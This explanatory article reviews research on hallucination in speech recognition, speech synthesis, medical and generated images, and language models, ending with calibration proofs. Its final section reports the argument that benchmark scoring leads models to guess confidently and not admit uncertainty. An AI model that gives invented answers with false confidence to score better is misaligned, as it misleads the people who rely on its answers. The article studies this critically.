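If the problem is that Whisper rarely leaves a transcript empty, the obvious remedy is to train it on non-speech audio with empty transcripts. Zolkepli measured the drawbacks of this training by comparing five versions of Whisper, three from OpenAI and two that the Malaysian company Mesolitica trained further on Malay speech and non-speech audio. Zolkepli also had a speech synthesiser say the stock phrases aloud and counted how often each version transcribed them.

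| Version | Words over room tone | Words over music | Words over other sounds | Spoken phrases recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| large-v2 | 85.7% | 98.7% | 98.8% | 63.6% |
| large-v3 | 61.9% | 97.0% | 89.9% | 69.8% |
| turbo | 59.5% | 96.7% | 80.7% | 68.0% |
| Malaysian v2 | 35.7% | 69.7% | 76.0% | 31.3% |
| Malaysian turbo-v3 | 16.7% | 31.0% | 9.3% | 41.1% |

Across the five versions, those that wrote more words over non-speech also tended to recover more real phrases, with a correlation of +0.63. Zolkepli calls this the paper's central measurement, but it is weak evidence. With only five points, a correlation of that size would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. It also comes entirely from the gap between OpenAI's versions and the Malaysian ones. Within each group, the version that wrote the most over non-speech recovered the fewest phrases. The phrases are in 83 languages,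 and the Malaysian versions had become very poor at most languages other than Malay and English, which could explain their low recovery without any trade-off. However, Malaysian turbo-v3 does seem to have learned to suppress speech, since it returned nothing for 58% of the clips of repeated speech.

Zolkepli's training experiment is much stronger evidence. It compares 33 pairs of further-trained versions of large-v3. In each pair, one version learned from a mixture in which 77% of the clips had an empty transcript, and the other learned from the same mixture plus 22,845 clips of the stock phrases spoken aloud. Before this training, large-v3 recovered 69.8% of the test phrases. No version trained without the spoken phrases recovered more than 60.2%. The one that least often wrote words on real recordings without a voice did so on only 7.1% of them, but it recovered 29.2% of the phrases and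 made three times as many errors on English audiobooks.

Adding the spoken phrases reduced invented words on the voiceless recordings in 31 of the 33 pairs and raised recovery in 32. In the best version, the rate of invented words fell from 61.9% to 2.4% (one clip out of 42) on room tone and from 99.9% to 47.8% on the voiceless recordings, while recovery rose to 82.7%. Zolkepli had collected many of the voiceless recordings because large-v3 failed on them, so the 99.9% is not a rate for ordinary audio. The recovery test also uses the same kind of synthetic speech as the training. Even the best version was worse than the original across 58 languages.

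Wang and colleagues got a similar result by training on noise alone. After they trained the whole decoder on noise with empty transcripts, it invented text for 0.01% of the UrbanSound8K clips, but its word error rate on real speech was 100%. They then trained only three of the 20 attention heads in each decoder layer. An attention head is a component that selects which earlier material the network draws on. The share of clips with invented text fell from 99.97% to 15.51%, while errors on audiobooks rose from 2.12% to 2.19%. This small increase may understate the damage to speech recognition, because Malaysian v2 also matched large-v3 on audiobooks but failed badly in most other languages.

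In these experiments, versions of Whisper trained both to suppress and to transcribe the same phrases improved at both tasks. If Whisper could not have distinguished silence from speech, training could have reduced invented words only by making it write less overall, and it would have lost real speech in proportion. The recordings therefore contained the information needed to tell silence from speech, but the original training had not taught Whisper to use it.

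### Does Whisper register that nobody is speaking?

Two groups looked for that information inside the network in 2026. Aparin and colleagues recorded the encoder's activity on non-speech clips and trained a simple classifier to predict which clips would get past Whisper's checks. For large-v3, the classifier ranked a clip that got past the checks above one that did not about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better with activity from the encoder's later layers.

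Aparin and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses this activity as thousands of features, only a few of them active at once. Shifting ten features in each of two layers reduced the share of clips that got through from 86.88% to 27.33%. The error rate on clean English audiobooks rose from 2.11% to 3.70%, and the character error rate on one set of Chinese recordings rose from 9.29% to 59.92%. They attribute part of the damage to the autoencoder, which had probably not been trained on Chinese speech.

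Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, worked on the decoder instead. They compared its activity on non-speech clips that produced text and on those that did not, and found the few directions in which it differed most. Removing those directions during transcription raised the no-speech probability, often past the 0.6 threshold. On UrbanSound8K, clips with invented text fell from 76.08% to 0.87%. But Whisper large-v3 then classified 10.50% of clean audiobook clips as silence, up from 0.04%.

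They also tried a gentler version, which edits the decoder only when the unedited model gives a no-speech probability of at least 5%. Whisper then invented text for 2.74% of UrbanSound8K clips and wrongly rejected 2.86% of audiobook clips. Clips below the 5% threshold keep their original transcripts, so any invented text in them is included in that 2.74%. At least 96% of the clips for which unedited Whisper invented text must therefore have had a no-speech probability of 5% or more. For most real speech, that probability was near zero. Whisper therefore usually gave these clips a higher no-speech probability than real speech, but usually not one high enough to stop the text.

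Neither experiment directly shows that Whisper represents the absence of speech, because both compare non-speech clips that trigger text with non-speech clips that don't. A classifier that separated speech from non-speech would be a more direct test. The edits also don't show where the fault begins. Whisper invents less text when researchers alter the encoder, a late layer of the decoder or three attention heads, and Zolkepli found that further training worked best when it also changed the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. A change in any of these places can compensate for a problem that began somewhere else.

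### When the script is complete

Text-to-speech systems turn a script into speech, the reverse of what Whisper does, so their source contains every word they should produce. Many recent ones are language models whose tokens stand for short pieces of sound. These models predict each token from the script and the sound so far, and they sometimes skip, repeat or add words.

Researchers use "hallucination" more loosely for speech synthesis than for transcription. *AlignDPO* (2026) applies it to omissions, repetitions and fabrications of content words, but not to fillers such as "hmm". *Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech* (2026) uses it only for runs of at least 20 substituted or inserted words, and calls a run of ten or more missing words a skip.

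Weak evidence is an unlikely cause of these errors, because nothing in the script is missing or blurred. *Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech* tested Qwen3-TTS, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, by generating each passage ten times and scoring the worst attempt. The word error rate was 5.4% on prompts of fewer than 500 words, but 35.2% when prompts from the same dataset were joined into texts of more than 1,500 words. The words were just as clear in the longer texts, but the model had more chances to lose its place.

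The model's attention heads support that explanation. In accurate recordings, several heads move steadily through the script as the speech advances, in much the same way for different texts and voices. In inaccurate ones, this alignment breaks down. There is evidence that the breakdown is a cause of the errors and not only a symptom of some other failure. *Eliminating stability hallucinations in llm-based tts models via attention guidance* (2025) reports fewer repetitions and omissions after training CosyVoice2, another speech model, to maintain the alignment. *AlignDPO* finds that forcing attention to follow the script during generation also helps a model that has not learned to do so.

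The prior may still explain what happens after the model loses its place in the script. *Experience-Calibrated Contrastive Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based Text-to-Speech* (2026) distinguishes the start of an error from its spread, in which each faulty piece of sound influences the next. *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (2025) describes speech that no longer matches the words of the script but is still intelligible and related to it in meaning. A model that produces such speech is presumably relying on what speech is usually like, so the prior overrides the evidence, as with the four-eared rabbits. A skipped sentence is harder to attribute to the prior, since the model has put nothing in its place.

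Some of these models, like Whisper, also have trouble stopping. Zolkepli's employer, Scicom, makes a speech synthesiser that can take either the name of a built-in voice or a recording of a voice to copy. On the same 184 clips, the output with a named voice was about the right length. With a recording to copy, the typical output was 3.27 times too long, and the model kept talking after two-word phrases. It spoke the script equally completely in both cases.

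Low confidence does not reliably identify these errors. The GFlowNets paper found that some skipped characters coincide with high uncertainty, while in other errors the model's uncertainty falls as it makes the mistake. A filter for low confidence would miss the second kind, just as Whisper's own check lets through a "thank you" that the model produced with high confidence.

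## Does the account explain invented detail in images?

Image systems allow a stricter test of the prior account than speech systems do, because researchers often know exactly what the input leaves out. The physics of a scanner determines which parts of an image its measurements can reveal, whereas nobody can list everything that a muffled recording leaves open. Image systems also vary more in how much the input determines the output. A scan determines most of the image, a prompt determines a few features of it, and some models generate images with no input at all.

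### What a measurement leaves open

If a scanner measures only the sum of an image's two pixels, and that sum is 10, the image could be (8, 2), (5, 5) or (1, 9), and the measurement gives no reason to prefer any of them. These images differ only by changes that leave the sum the same, such as adding 3 to the left pixel and subtracting 3 from the right. The set of all changes the scanner cannot detect is its null space. Every image splits into a measured part and a null part. For (8, 2), the measured part is (5, 5) and the null part is (3, −3).

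Real null spaces are much larger. An MRI scanner records how strongly each of many wave patterns, from coarse to fine, contributes to the image, and a quicker scan skips some of them. Shrinking a CT image has a similar effect. If a program replaces each four-by-four block of pixels with its average, 16 numbers become one, and any change to the block that keeps the average the same has no effect on the smaller image.

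*Hallucinations in medical devices*, by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, compares two faulty CT images. In one, a network given an image shrunk by a factor of four turned one loop of bowel into two. The other has a more ordinary fault, lines that run across the picture because the scanner measured the body from a limited range of angles. A radiologist can recognise the lines and trace them to the scanner, but cannot do this with the extra loop. The FDA researchers argue that no processing can recover detail the device did not measure, so a network fills the gap with what it has learned from other people's scans. This is the prior account applied to a null space, the part of an image that the measurements do not determine.

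A larger gap does not always make the errors more deceptive. The FDA researchers think that if a scanner covered only half of a body part and a network predicted the rest, the result might be so distorted that experts would easily reject it.

### Isolating what the prior added

In *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020) used the split between measured and null parts to map the errors that come from an imperfect prior. Suppose the true image is (8, 2), the scanner measures a sum of 10, and a network returns (4, 8). The network's pixels add up to 12, so the measured part of its answer is (6, 6). The scanner's reading gives (5, 5), and the difference, (1, 1), is the measurement-space hallucination map. The null part of the network's answer is (−2, 2), while the true null part is (3, −3). The difference, (−5, 5), is the null-space hallucination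 map. The two maps add up to the total error, (−4, 6).

Computing the first map does not require the true image, so a reconstruction program can find and correct that error while it runs. Computing the second map requires the true null part, which the scan does not contain, so researchers can do it only in experiments where they already have the true image. The Fisher-information score of Sampson and Melchior avoids this requirement, but it does not measure error.

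The null-space map also shows no hallucination in any pixel where the method added no null part. By this definition, the answer (5, 5) contains no hallucination, although each pixel is wrong by 3 and the bright spot on the left is missing. Like the grey shoe, the picture is unhelpful but contains no invented detail.

Bhadra and colleagues tried the maps on a simulated MRI scanner that recorded a third of the usual data. They trained a U-Net, a common type of image-to-image network, on 2,500 adult brain images and compared it with two methods that learn nothing from other scans, one of which favours images made of smooth patches. On 69 new adult images, the U-Net's null-space errors were mostly small, and it kept fine structures that the other methods smoothed away. On 69 images of children treated for epilepsy, its errors were about as large as those of the other methods, and it drew false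 structures. One would expect this if the network filled the null space with adult anatomy, although the children's images also came from different scanners.

One false structure in the adult images appeared with all three methods. It came from noise that the researchers had added to imitate errors in their model of the scanner, and the null-space map correctly excluded it. An ordinary error map, which subtracts the true image from the reconstruction, does not separate such errors from those caused by the prior.

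A false detail in the null space can fit the measurement perfectly. In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced false details in brain MRI images, some that contradicted the simulated measurement and some that agreed with it. Within the altered patches, the details that agreed with the measurement fitted it better than ordinary reconstructions (average squared error of 0.003 compared with 0.006) but were further from the true image (0.041 compared with 0.022). Two experts who looked at a mixture of altered and ordinary reconstructions told them apart 50.5% of the time, no better than guessing. When two experts marked suspected hallucinations in 50 images, their agreement was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

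### How much room there is for invention

The size of the gap depends on the patient as well as the scanner. If each pixel in the two-pixel image must be between 0 and 10, a sum of 10 allows the left pixel any value in that range, while a sum of 1 limits it to between 0 and 1. The null space is the same in both cases, but the possible error is a tenth as large in the second.

Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, turned this observation into a general method. For a given measurement, they look for all the realistic images that could have produced it and calculate how far apart the two most different ones are. They prove that a realistic reconstruction that fits its measurement cannot add a false detail larger than the widest such gap the scanner allows. They also prove that some small false details are unavoidable for any method that responds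 very little to noise, or that fits the measurement and gives nearly the same answer every time. In practice, they estimate the gap from a collection of sample images, without needing the true image. The estimate therefore depends on what the collection contains. If no image in it shows a rare tumour, the calculation will not count that tumour among the possibilities.

According to these results, hallucination comes partly from the problem itself, so a better network cannot remove it entirely. The null space determines where a network has to guess, but the choice of network still matters because two networks can guess differently. Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025), in *CHEM*, measured how far the fine detail in sharpened galaxy images and enlarged photographs strayed beyond a margin of error that they had calibrated on other images. They found a trade-off between accuracy and hallucination,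 but also that networks of similar accuracy can hallucinate to different degrees.

It is less clear how often such guesses cause problems in hospitals. Iagaru and colleagues quote a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a deep-learning method for reconstructing fast MRI scans. Compared with standard scans, image quality was as good or better in 95.7% of the sequences, but new artefacts appeared in 84.8% of them. Some artefacts in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, but other scans of the same patients confirmed there were no lesions there. The 84.8% covers artefacts of every kind, so it is not a rate of hallucination, and the faster scanning itself, rather than the network, may have caused some of them.

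### Instability

A reconstruction can also go wrong because the network is too sensitive to a weak measurement. Suppose the two-pixel scanner takes a second reading, equal to 0.01 times the difference between the pixels. The flat image (5, 5) gives a second reading of 0, and the image (8, 2) gives 0.06. A network that reproduces both images perfectly must change each pixel by 3 when this reading changes by 0.06.

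If the noise in the second reading has a standard deviation of 0.1, a patient whose true image is flat will get a reading of 0.06 or more in about 27% of scans, and the network may then draw a bright spot that is not there. A network that ignored the second reading would be stable, but it would give both patients the same image, which would be wrong for at least one of them.

*The troublesome kernel* (2020) proves general results of this kind, "kernel" being another word for null space. A method that performs too well on one image can wrongly transfer details from that image to another. One that performs too well on two or more images may do the same or become unstable, so that a tiny change in the measurement produces a large change in the picture. Neither fault is rare, and standard training may encourage both, because it rewards a network for reproducing training images more accurately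 than the measurements justify.

Instability is a second cause of invented detail, and it does not fit the account in which the prior dominates when the evidence is weak. With noise of 0.1, a reading of 0.06 favours the bright spot over the flat image by only about 1.2 to 1, so under Bayes' rule the choice would depend almost entirely on the prior. The unstable network instead gives the reading far too much weight. The vision-language models that counted two ears on a four-eared rabbit had the opposite fault, giving the image too little weight.

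The false spot may look just like one that came from the prior, since the network learned its shape from training images. Repeating the scan could help distinguish the two. A detail caused by noise should change or disappear when the noise changes, while a network that always fills a gap the same way will draw the same detail again.

### Pictures drawn from a prompt

A prompt determines much less of a picture than a scan does. If someone asks for a clock on a kitchen wall without giving a time, the model still has to put the hands somewhere. Users of image generators have often noticed that the hands point to about ten past ten, as they usually do in watch advertisements. The prior fills the gap, and the result is not an error because any time would satisfy the request.

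Other reports involve prompts that do specify the detail. People have asked for a clock at half past three and received one at ten past ten, or asked for a wine glass filled to the brim and received one filled to the usual level. These are anecdotes, so they do not show how often the failure happens, and image models have changed quickly, so the newest ones may no longer have it. But weak evidence cannot explain these failures, because "half past three" leaves only one correct position for each hand.

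The way these models are trained suggests how a default could survive such a prompt. They learn from captioned pictures, and captions seldom give the time on a clock. If most clocks in the pictures show ten past ten whatever the caption says, a model will learn that words about time have little to do with the position of the hands. In terms of Bayes' rule, it has learned a likelihood that is almost the same for every position. The prompt contains enough information, but the model has not learned to use it. The clock is therefore a case of overridden evidence, much like Whisper's transcripts of empty rooms.

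The closest controlled evidence is the four-eared rabbit test, which Alzahrani and colleagues ran on models that produce text from images. A similar test of image generators would pair an ordinary request with an unusual one that differs in a single detail and count how often the ordinary detail appears in both pictures. Researchers could also train a classifier to recover the requested time from the model's internal representation of the prompt. If the classifier succeeded, the requested time would have reached the part of the model that draws the picture and been lost there, whereas if it failed, the fault would lie in how the model encodes language.

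Medical image generators provide examples of both weak and overridden evidence. Some produce a mammogram from only a breast type. *Hallucinations in medical devices* warns that these models can hallucinate features unrelated to the requested type even if the image matches it. Other generators convert one kind of scan into another, such as PET into CT. A PET scan records the activity of a radioactive tracer and a CT scan records how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays, so patients with the same PET image could have different CT images. The FDA researchers consider hallucination inevitable in that conversion and advise against it.

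In another cited case, a model converted one type of MRI scan (FLAIR) into another (T1) and added tumours that the original did not show. FLAIR images often show tumours clearly, so the original probably contained evidence that there were none, which the output contradicted.

### Pictures drawn from no input

Some models take no prompt and turn random noise into a picture that should resemble those in the training data. With no input, the posterior is the prior, so a model that sampled correctly from an accurate prior would never draw anything impossible. A lack of evidence therefore cannot explain impossible pictures.

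*Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* tested this on data simple enough for the researchers to know the true probabilities. They drew 50,000 numbers from three narrow clusters centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. A number such as 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the nearest centre and never appeared in the data. They trained a diffusion model on the numbers and generated 100 million samples from it. A small share fell between the clusters. The researchers call this blending mode interpolation, where a "mode" is a cluster of likely examples.

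The cause lies in how a diffusion model estimates the slope of the logarithm of the probability. At each step, this estimate gives the direction in which to move a sample to make it more likely. In the final steps, when little noise remains, the true slope is about −200 just to the left of 1.5, which moves a sample towards 1, and about +200 just to the right, which moves it towards 2. The slope changes from one value to the other within a distance of about 0.015. A neural network learns a smoother curve, so the push is too weak across a wider region around 1.5, and some samples remain there.

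When the researchers replaced the network's estimate with the true slope and changed nothing else, no samples landed between the clusters. The fault was therefore in the learned prior, not the sampling method. Samples between clusters became rarer when the model had more training data or took more steps to produce each sample. Moving the third cluster from 3 to 4 also greatly reduced the number of samples between it and its neighbour. With 25 clusters in a grid, the model blended only the nearest clusters.

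The experiment with shapes produced the same kind of error in pictures. Each training image had separate columns for a triangle, a square and a pentagon, and each shape was present half the time. No training image contained the same shape twice, but about 5% of the generated images did. These images combine shapes that are common in the training data in a way that never occurs there.

The test on hands used 5,000 clear photographs against a plain white background. Among the generated hands that the researchers labelled, 88 had five fingers and 40 had more or fewer. Some people in the photographs were folding their fingers, so a hand with a finger missing might imitate a real picture, but hands with six to eight fingers do not. The experiment therefore rules out one common explanation for badly drawn hands, that they are small or partly hidden in most training pictures, as a necessary cause.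 It cannot exclude the explanation that hands are hard to draw because their anatomy is complicated. That explanation may also be compatible with blending between clusters, since a hand with many possible poses has many clusters to blend.

*Hallucinations in medical devices* lists similar errors in synthetic medical images, such as pictures of the back of an eye with several optic discs, where a real eye has one. The duplicated disc resembles the duplicated square, but the paper does not test whether mode interpolation caused the extra discs.

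Whisper often assigned high confidence to its stock phrases, but diffusion models show some instability when they produce impossible pictures. In the final steps of generation, the model's estimate of the finished picture kept changing for impossible pictures but settled for the others. A filter based on this difference removed 95% of the impossible shape pictures while keeping 95% of the rest. For pictures of hands, it removed 80% of the impossible ones and kept 81% of the rest.

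*RODS* (Tian, Jin and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea further, using photographs of animal faces, human faces and hands. At each step, the method checks whether the learned slope changes abruptly near the current sample, and if so it moves more cautiously. Without retraining the model, it detected over 70% of hallucinated samples and corrected more than 25%. This supports the view that errors in the learned slope cause some of the impossible pictures. The remaining cases may have another cause, or the correction may have been too weak.

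The flaw can also get worse if models train on one another's pictures. In the mode-interpolation experiments, each new model was trained on the last one's output, and the share of pictures with duplicated shapes grew rapidly. In the test with 25 clusters, they had almost merged into one by the twentieth generation. A later model may learn its training data accurately and still have a flawed prior, because that data already contains the earlier models' mistakes.

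Flawed priors can affect reconstruction too, although they are harder to detect when the input is also incomplete. Jin and colleagues made much the same cautious change to face restoration. Its success alone does not prove that the prior was flawed, because a more cautious method could also get closer to the originals by drawing more average faces. One of their examples is stronger evidence, in which the standard method added part of a pair of glasses when it sharpened a blurred face. With an accurate prior, the method could have added a whole pair by mistake, but it would very rarely have added only part of one.

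## Does the account explain false statements by language models?

A language model can make a false statement whether its prompt includes a document or only a question. When there is a document, a reader can check the answer against it, much as one checks a transcript against a recording. It is less clear what counts as evidence when there is only a question, because the model has to answer from its weights, the numbers adjusted during training.

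### When the prompt contains a document

When a model is given a document, researchers can separate its prior from the evidence. The document is the evidence, and the answer the model gives without it shows the prior. Researchers call a disagreement between the two a context-memory conflict. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), Longpre and colleagues formalised such conflicts in 2021, and later experiments found that models rely strongly on evidence in the prompt when it is coherent.

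How often a model follows the document also depends on how well it has learned the fact. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tested five models in cases where the document competes directly with the model's own answer. Llama, Meta's open model, followed the document 84.6% of the time on facts it had learned weakly and 53.8% on facts it had learned well. Across the five models, the odds of following the document fell by 31% to 40% with each unit increase in the logarithm of a fact's popularity.

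Bayes' rule predicts this pattern, and it need not be a fault. Suppose documents are right 95% of the time, only two answers are possible, and a document contradicts the model's answer. If the model gave its own answer a probability of 60%, the document should raise the probability of the other answer from 40% to 93%. If the model gave its own answer 99.9%, the document should raise the probability of the other answer from 0.1% to only about 2%.

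This reasoning applies when the user wants to know what is true, but a user who asks what the document says wants the model to set its memory aside. *Task Matters* (2025) tested models on tasks of this kind, and every model did worse when the passage contradicted its memory than when the two agreed. In tasks where the models should have ignored the passage and answered from memory, a plausible false passage misled them more often than an implausible one.

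Some researchers have tried to find the prior and the evidence in separate parts of the network, and identified attention heads that mainly retrieve memorised facts and others that mainly pass on material from the prompt. But *Memory vs. Context?* reports that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict between memorised facts and the prompt changes slightly, so the two are not fully separate.

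Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) provide a clear case of overridden evidence in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They wrote paragraphs that fitted two similar scientists, added a fact that ruled out one of them, and had models choose between the two without using the web. On 2,925 such questions, eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek chose the wrong scientist 2.50% to 37.23% of the time. Many of these errors occurred even though the model answered separate questions about the relevant facts correctly.

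Hu and colleagues also wrote 500 questions about everyday choices in which an obvious association suggests the wrong option. For example, a question might ask whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. Gemini got 3.6% of these questions wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. The questions were designed to mislead, so these are not error rates for ordinary use.

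Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to associations that were more frequent in the training data, and they prove that a frequent association can prevail under certain assumptions. One assumption is that, once there are two candidates, the rest of the prompt does not change the balance between them, which amounts to assuming that the decisive fact has no effect on the choice. The theorem therefore describes what happens when a model overrides the evidence but does not explain why the model does so.

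### When the right answer is an unlikely sentence

A prompt can also contain all the necessary information in a form that the model has not learned to use. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so with a shift of one, "stay" becomes "tubz". The coded text completely determines the answer, so whether the decoded sentence is common should not matter.

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues found that the models they tested did better when the right answer was a probable string of words. When the models decoded shift ciphers with rarer shifts, their answers strayed further from the correct one, and those that strayed furthest were often well-known sayings or quotations. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. When a model has learned a task less well, the relationship it has learned between input and output is less certain,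 so the likelihood is weaker and the prior has more influence. The generated clocks that always show ten past ten may have the same cause.

Some failures on the ciphers don't fit this explanation. GPT-4 sometimes returned a sentence about decryption or ciphers, apparently because the instructions in the prompt contained words such as "cipher" and "decode". The content of those answers came from the input, but from the instructions instead of the text to be decoded.

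Models that write out their reasoning still show the effect. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024) tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. Its accuracy on shift ciphers was 47% for the least probable answers and 92% for the most probable. It also tended to write more when the answer was improbable, which suggests that those cases were harder. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) traces accuracy on the same task to the probability of the answer, memorisation and errors that accumulate over the steps, but concludes that the models also do some real reasoning. Both papers are two years old, and the effect may be smaller in current models.

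### When the model answers from memory

Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. The prize records are the reference, but the model has no access to them when it answers. To apply Bayes' rule here, one has to treat the training text as the source of the evidence. The evidence about a prize or a birthday is whatever that text stated about it, and the prior is what the rest of the text makes likely. The evidence is weak when the text seldom or never stated the fact.

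The account fits false statements by language models less easily than it fits errors from a noisy recording or a sparse scan. Researchers can estimate a speech recogniser's prior by removing the sound, but a language model stores its facts and its general expectations in the same weights, so researchers cannot simply remove one and keep the other. The model may also fail to retain a fact that the training text stated often, or may give it in answer to one wording of a question but not another.

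Invented answers from memory resemble common text, as the prior account predicts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. It can stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Each answer is the kind of phrase that acronyms often stand for, and ChatGPT's and DeepSeek's answers fit the letters.

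### Why a calibrated model gets birthdays wrong

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala prove that errors of this kind follow from good training. Their argument concerns base models, which have learned only to predict text, and covers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody can work out from other facts. They assume that the training text contains no false statements, so the errors cannot come from there.

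Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 20 million are about people whose birthday appears only once, perhaps in an obituary. The other 80 million are about people such as Einstein, whose birthday appears repeatedly.

The first step is to estimate how often new text of the same kind would give a birthday that the training text lacks. If we remove one of the 100 million statements at random, there is a 20% chance that it was the only one giving that person's birthday, in which case the remaining text lacks it. A new statement relates to the training text in much the same way as the removed statement relates to the remaining text, so about 20% of new statements should also give an unseen birthday. Statisticians call this share the missing mass, and the method of estimating it from facts that appear once goes back to Alan Turing.

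A model that predicts text well has to give these new birthdays some probability, because otherwise it would predict very badly whenever one turned up. Kalai and Vempala express this requirement as calibration, which here means that statements the model gives a certain probability occur about that often in real text. A calibrated model gives about 20% of its probability to unseen birthdays.

But nothing in the training text shows which unseen birthdays are true, so for each unseen person, the model can only spread its probability over 365 dates, of which 364 are wrong. If the model then generates birthday statements, about 20% of them will be about unseen people, so the error rate will be about 20% × 364/365, or 19.95%.

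The errors in this result are about birthdays the model never saw. The birthdays it saw once are used only to estimate how many it never saw. A model could remember all 20 million of the birthdays it saw once correctly and still have this error rate.

Kalai and colleagues later extended the proof to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

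Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. In the birthday example, s is 0.2, m is 364 and N is 100 million, so the error rate is at least 18.0%, less δ. With only a million examples, this lower bound falls to 8%, less δ. They also prove that a calibrated model need not have an error rate much above 20%.

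*Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the original bound gives no information once the training text grows past a certain size. That version is informative only if the ratio of false statements to true ones is much larger than the number of training documents, and for birthdays the ratio is only 364 to one. The version that does cover birthdays assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to turn up in new text.

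Where the assumptions hold, the result supports the prior account, because a birthday that never appeared in the training text is a clear case of prior-dominated output. As the account predicts, models seldom make mistakes about national capitals, which appear many times in training text. References to books and articles fit less well. Most publications appear in several places, so few should be missing from the training text, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models have too little capacity to store all the titles. If so, the evidence was available during training, but the weights did not retain it.

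The proof does not cover errors about a document in the prompt. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why these must occur, since a system that can check its answers against the document can discard those that fail. The same reasoning should apply to the words Whisper invents when it transcribes a recording of an empty room. It should not apply to false details in a scanner's null space, which do not change the measurement and so can pass any check against it.

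### Generating answers and judging them

Kalai and colleagues also derive the birthday result from a more general one, which compares generating statements with judging them. In the judging task, half of the statements are true and half are random errors, and a program has to tell which are which. Any language model can do this task if one counts a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/m. Leaving out the exact form of the correction terms, which are small when there are many more errors than valid answers and the model is well calibrated, they prove that

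error rate when generating ≳ 2 × error rate when judging

For example, a model that has never seen a person's birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model judges every date to be false. It is right about all the false statements and wrong about all the true ones, so its error rate is 50%. Twice 50%, less a correction of 1/364, is 99.725%. A model that guesses the date is actually wrong 364/365 of the time, or 99.726%.

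The factor of two arises because errors make up half of the judging test. There are m of them, so each makes up 1/(2m) of the test. If the model gives a false statement a probability above the threshold of 1/m, it generates that statement more than twice as often as the statement appears in the test. True statements below the threshold lead to errors less directly. A calibrated model has to generate statements from below the threshold about as often as they occur in real text, but it gives each true one a probability of at most 1/m, so most of what it generates there is false.

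This result covers any error that a model cannot distinguish from a valid statement, whatever the reason. Birthdays missing from the training data follow no pattern the model could learn, so it relies on its prior. Miscounting the Ds in DEEPSEEK has a different cause, because the prompt contains the whole word. Kalai and colleagues attribute the error to the way the model represents text, since it receives the word as the pieces D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that spells the word out first, counts the letters reliably. A third cause is false training text, from which a model can learn popular misconceptions. The evidence is then plentiful but wrong, so the model ends up with a flawed prior.

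This does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program never hallucinates if it answers only from a database and a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know." Such a program would predict ordinary text very badly, so it would not be calibrated. The proof therefore applies to base models, and further training can reduce their errors while making them less calibrated.

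### Does grading make models guess?

After the first stage of training, models go through post-training, which is meant to make them helpful and truthful. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after this stage because of how benchmarks award points. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though its rubric might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

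This adds something the account based on the prior lacks. Bayes' rule gives a probability for each answer, but whether to give the most likely answer or none depends on how bad a mistake would be. The prior explains why an invented birthday is a plausible date, but not why the model gives a date instead of declining to answer.

The prior may still be part of the reason. Kalai and Vempala note that people seldom start a sentence, break off and write that they have no idea, so a base model gives such a retraction little probability. Empty transcripts are likewise rare in Whisper's training data. But the prior cannot be the whole explanation, because the lower bound holds even if the training text contains many examples of "I don't know".

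The incentive argument would gain support if models with the same knowledge behaved differently when the penalty for errors changed. The 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues reports such a test on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower, so it ranks below o4-mini on accuracy. When the questions come with the scoring rule for errors and an instruction to make a best guess if there is no penalty, GPT-5-mini becomes the more accurate of the two. It had apparently been abstaining on some questions that it could have guessed correctly.

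Kalai and colleagues then ran four larger models on the same questions. They also tried a simple check, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The table gives percentages of all questions, derived from their published scores and accurate to within about a percentage point.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct with check | Wrong with check | No answer with check |
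|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
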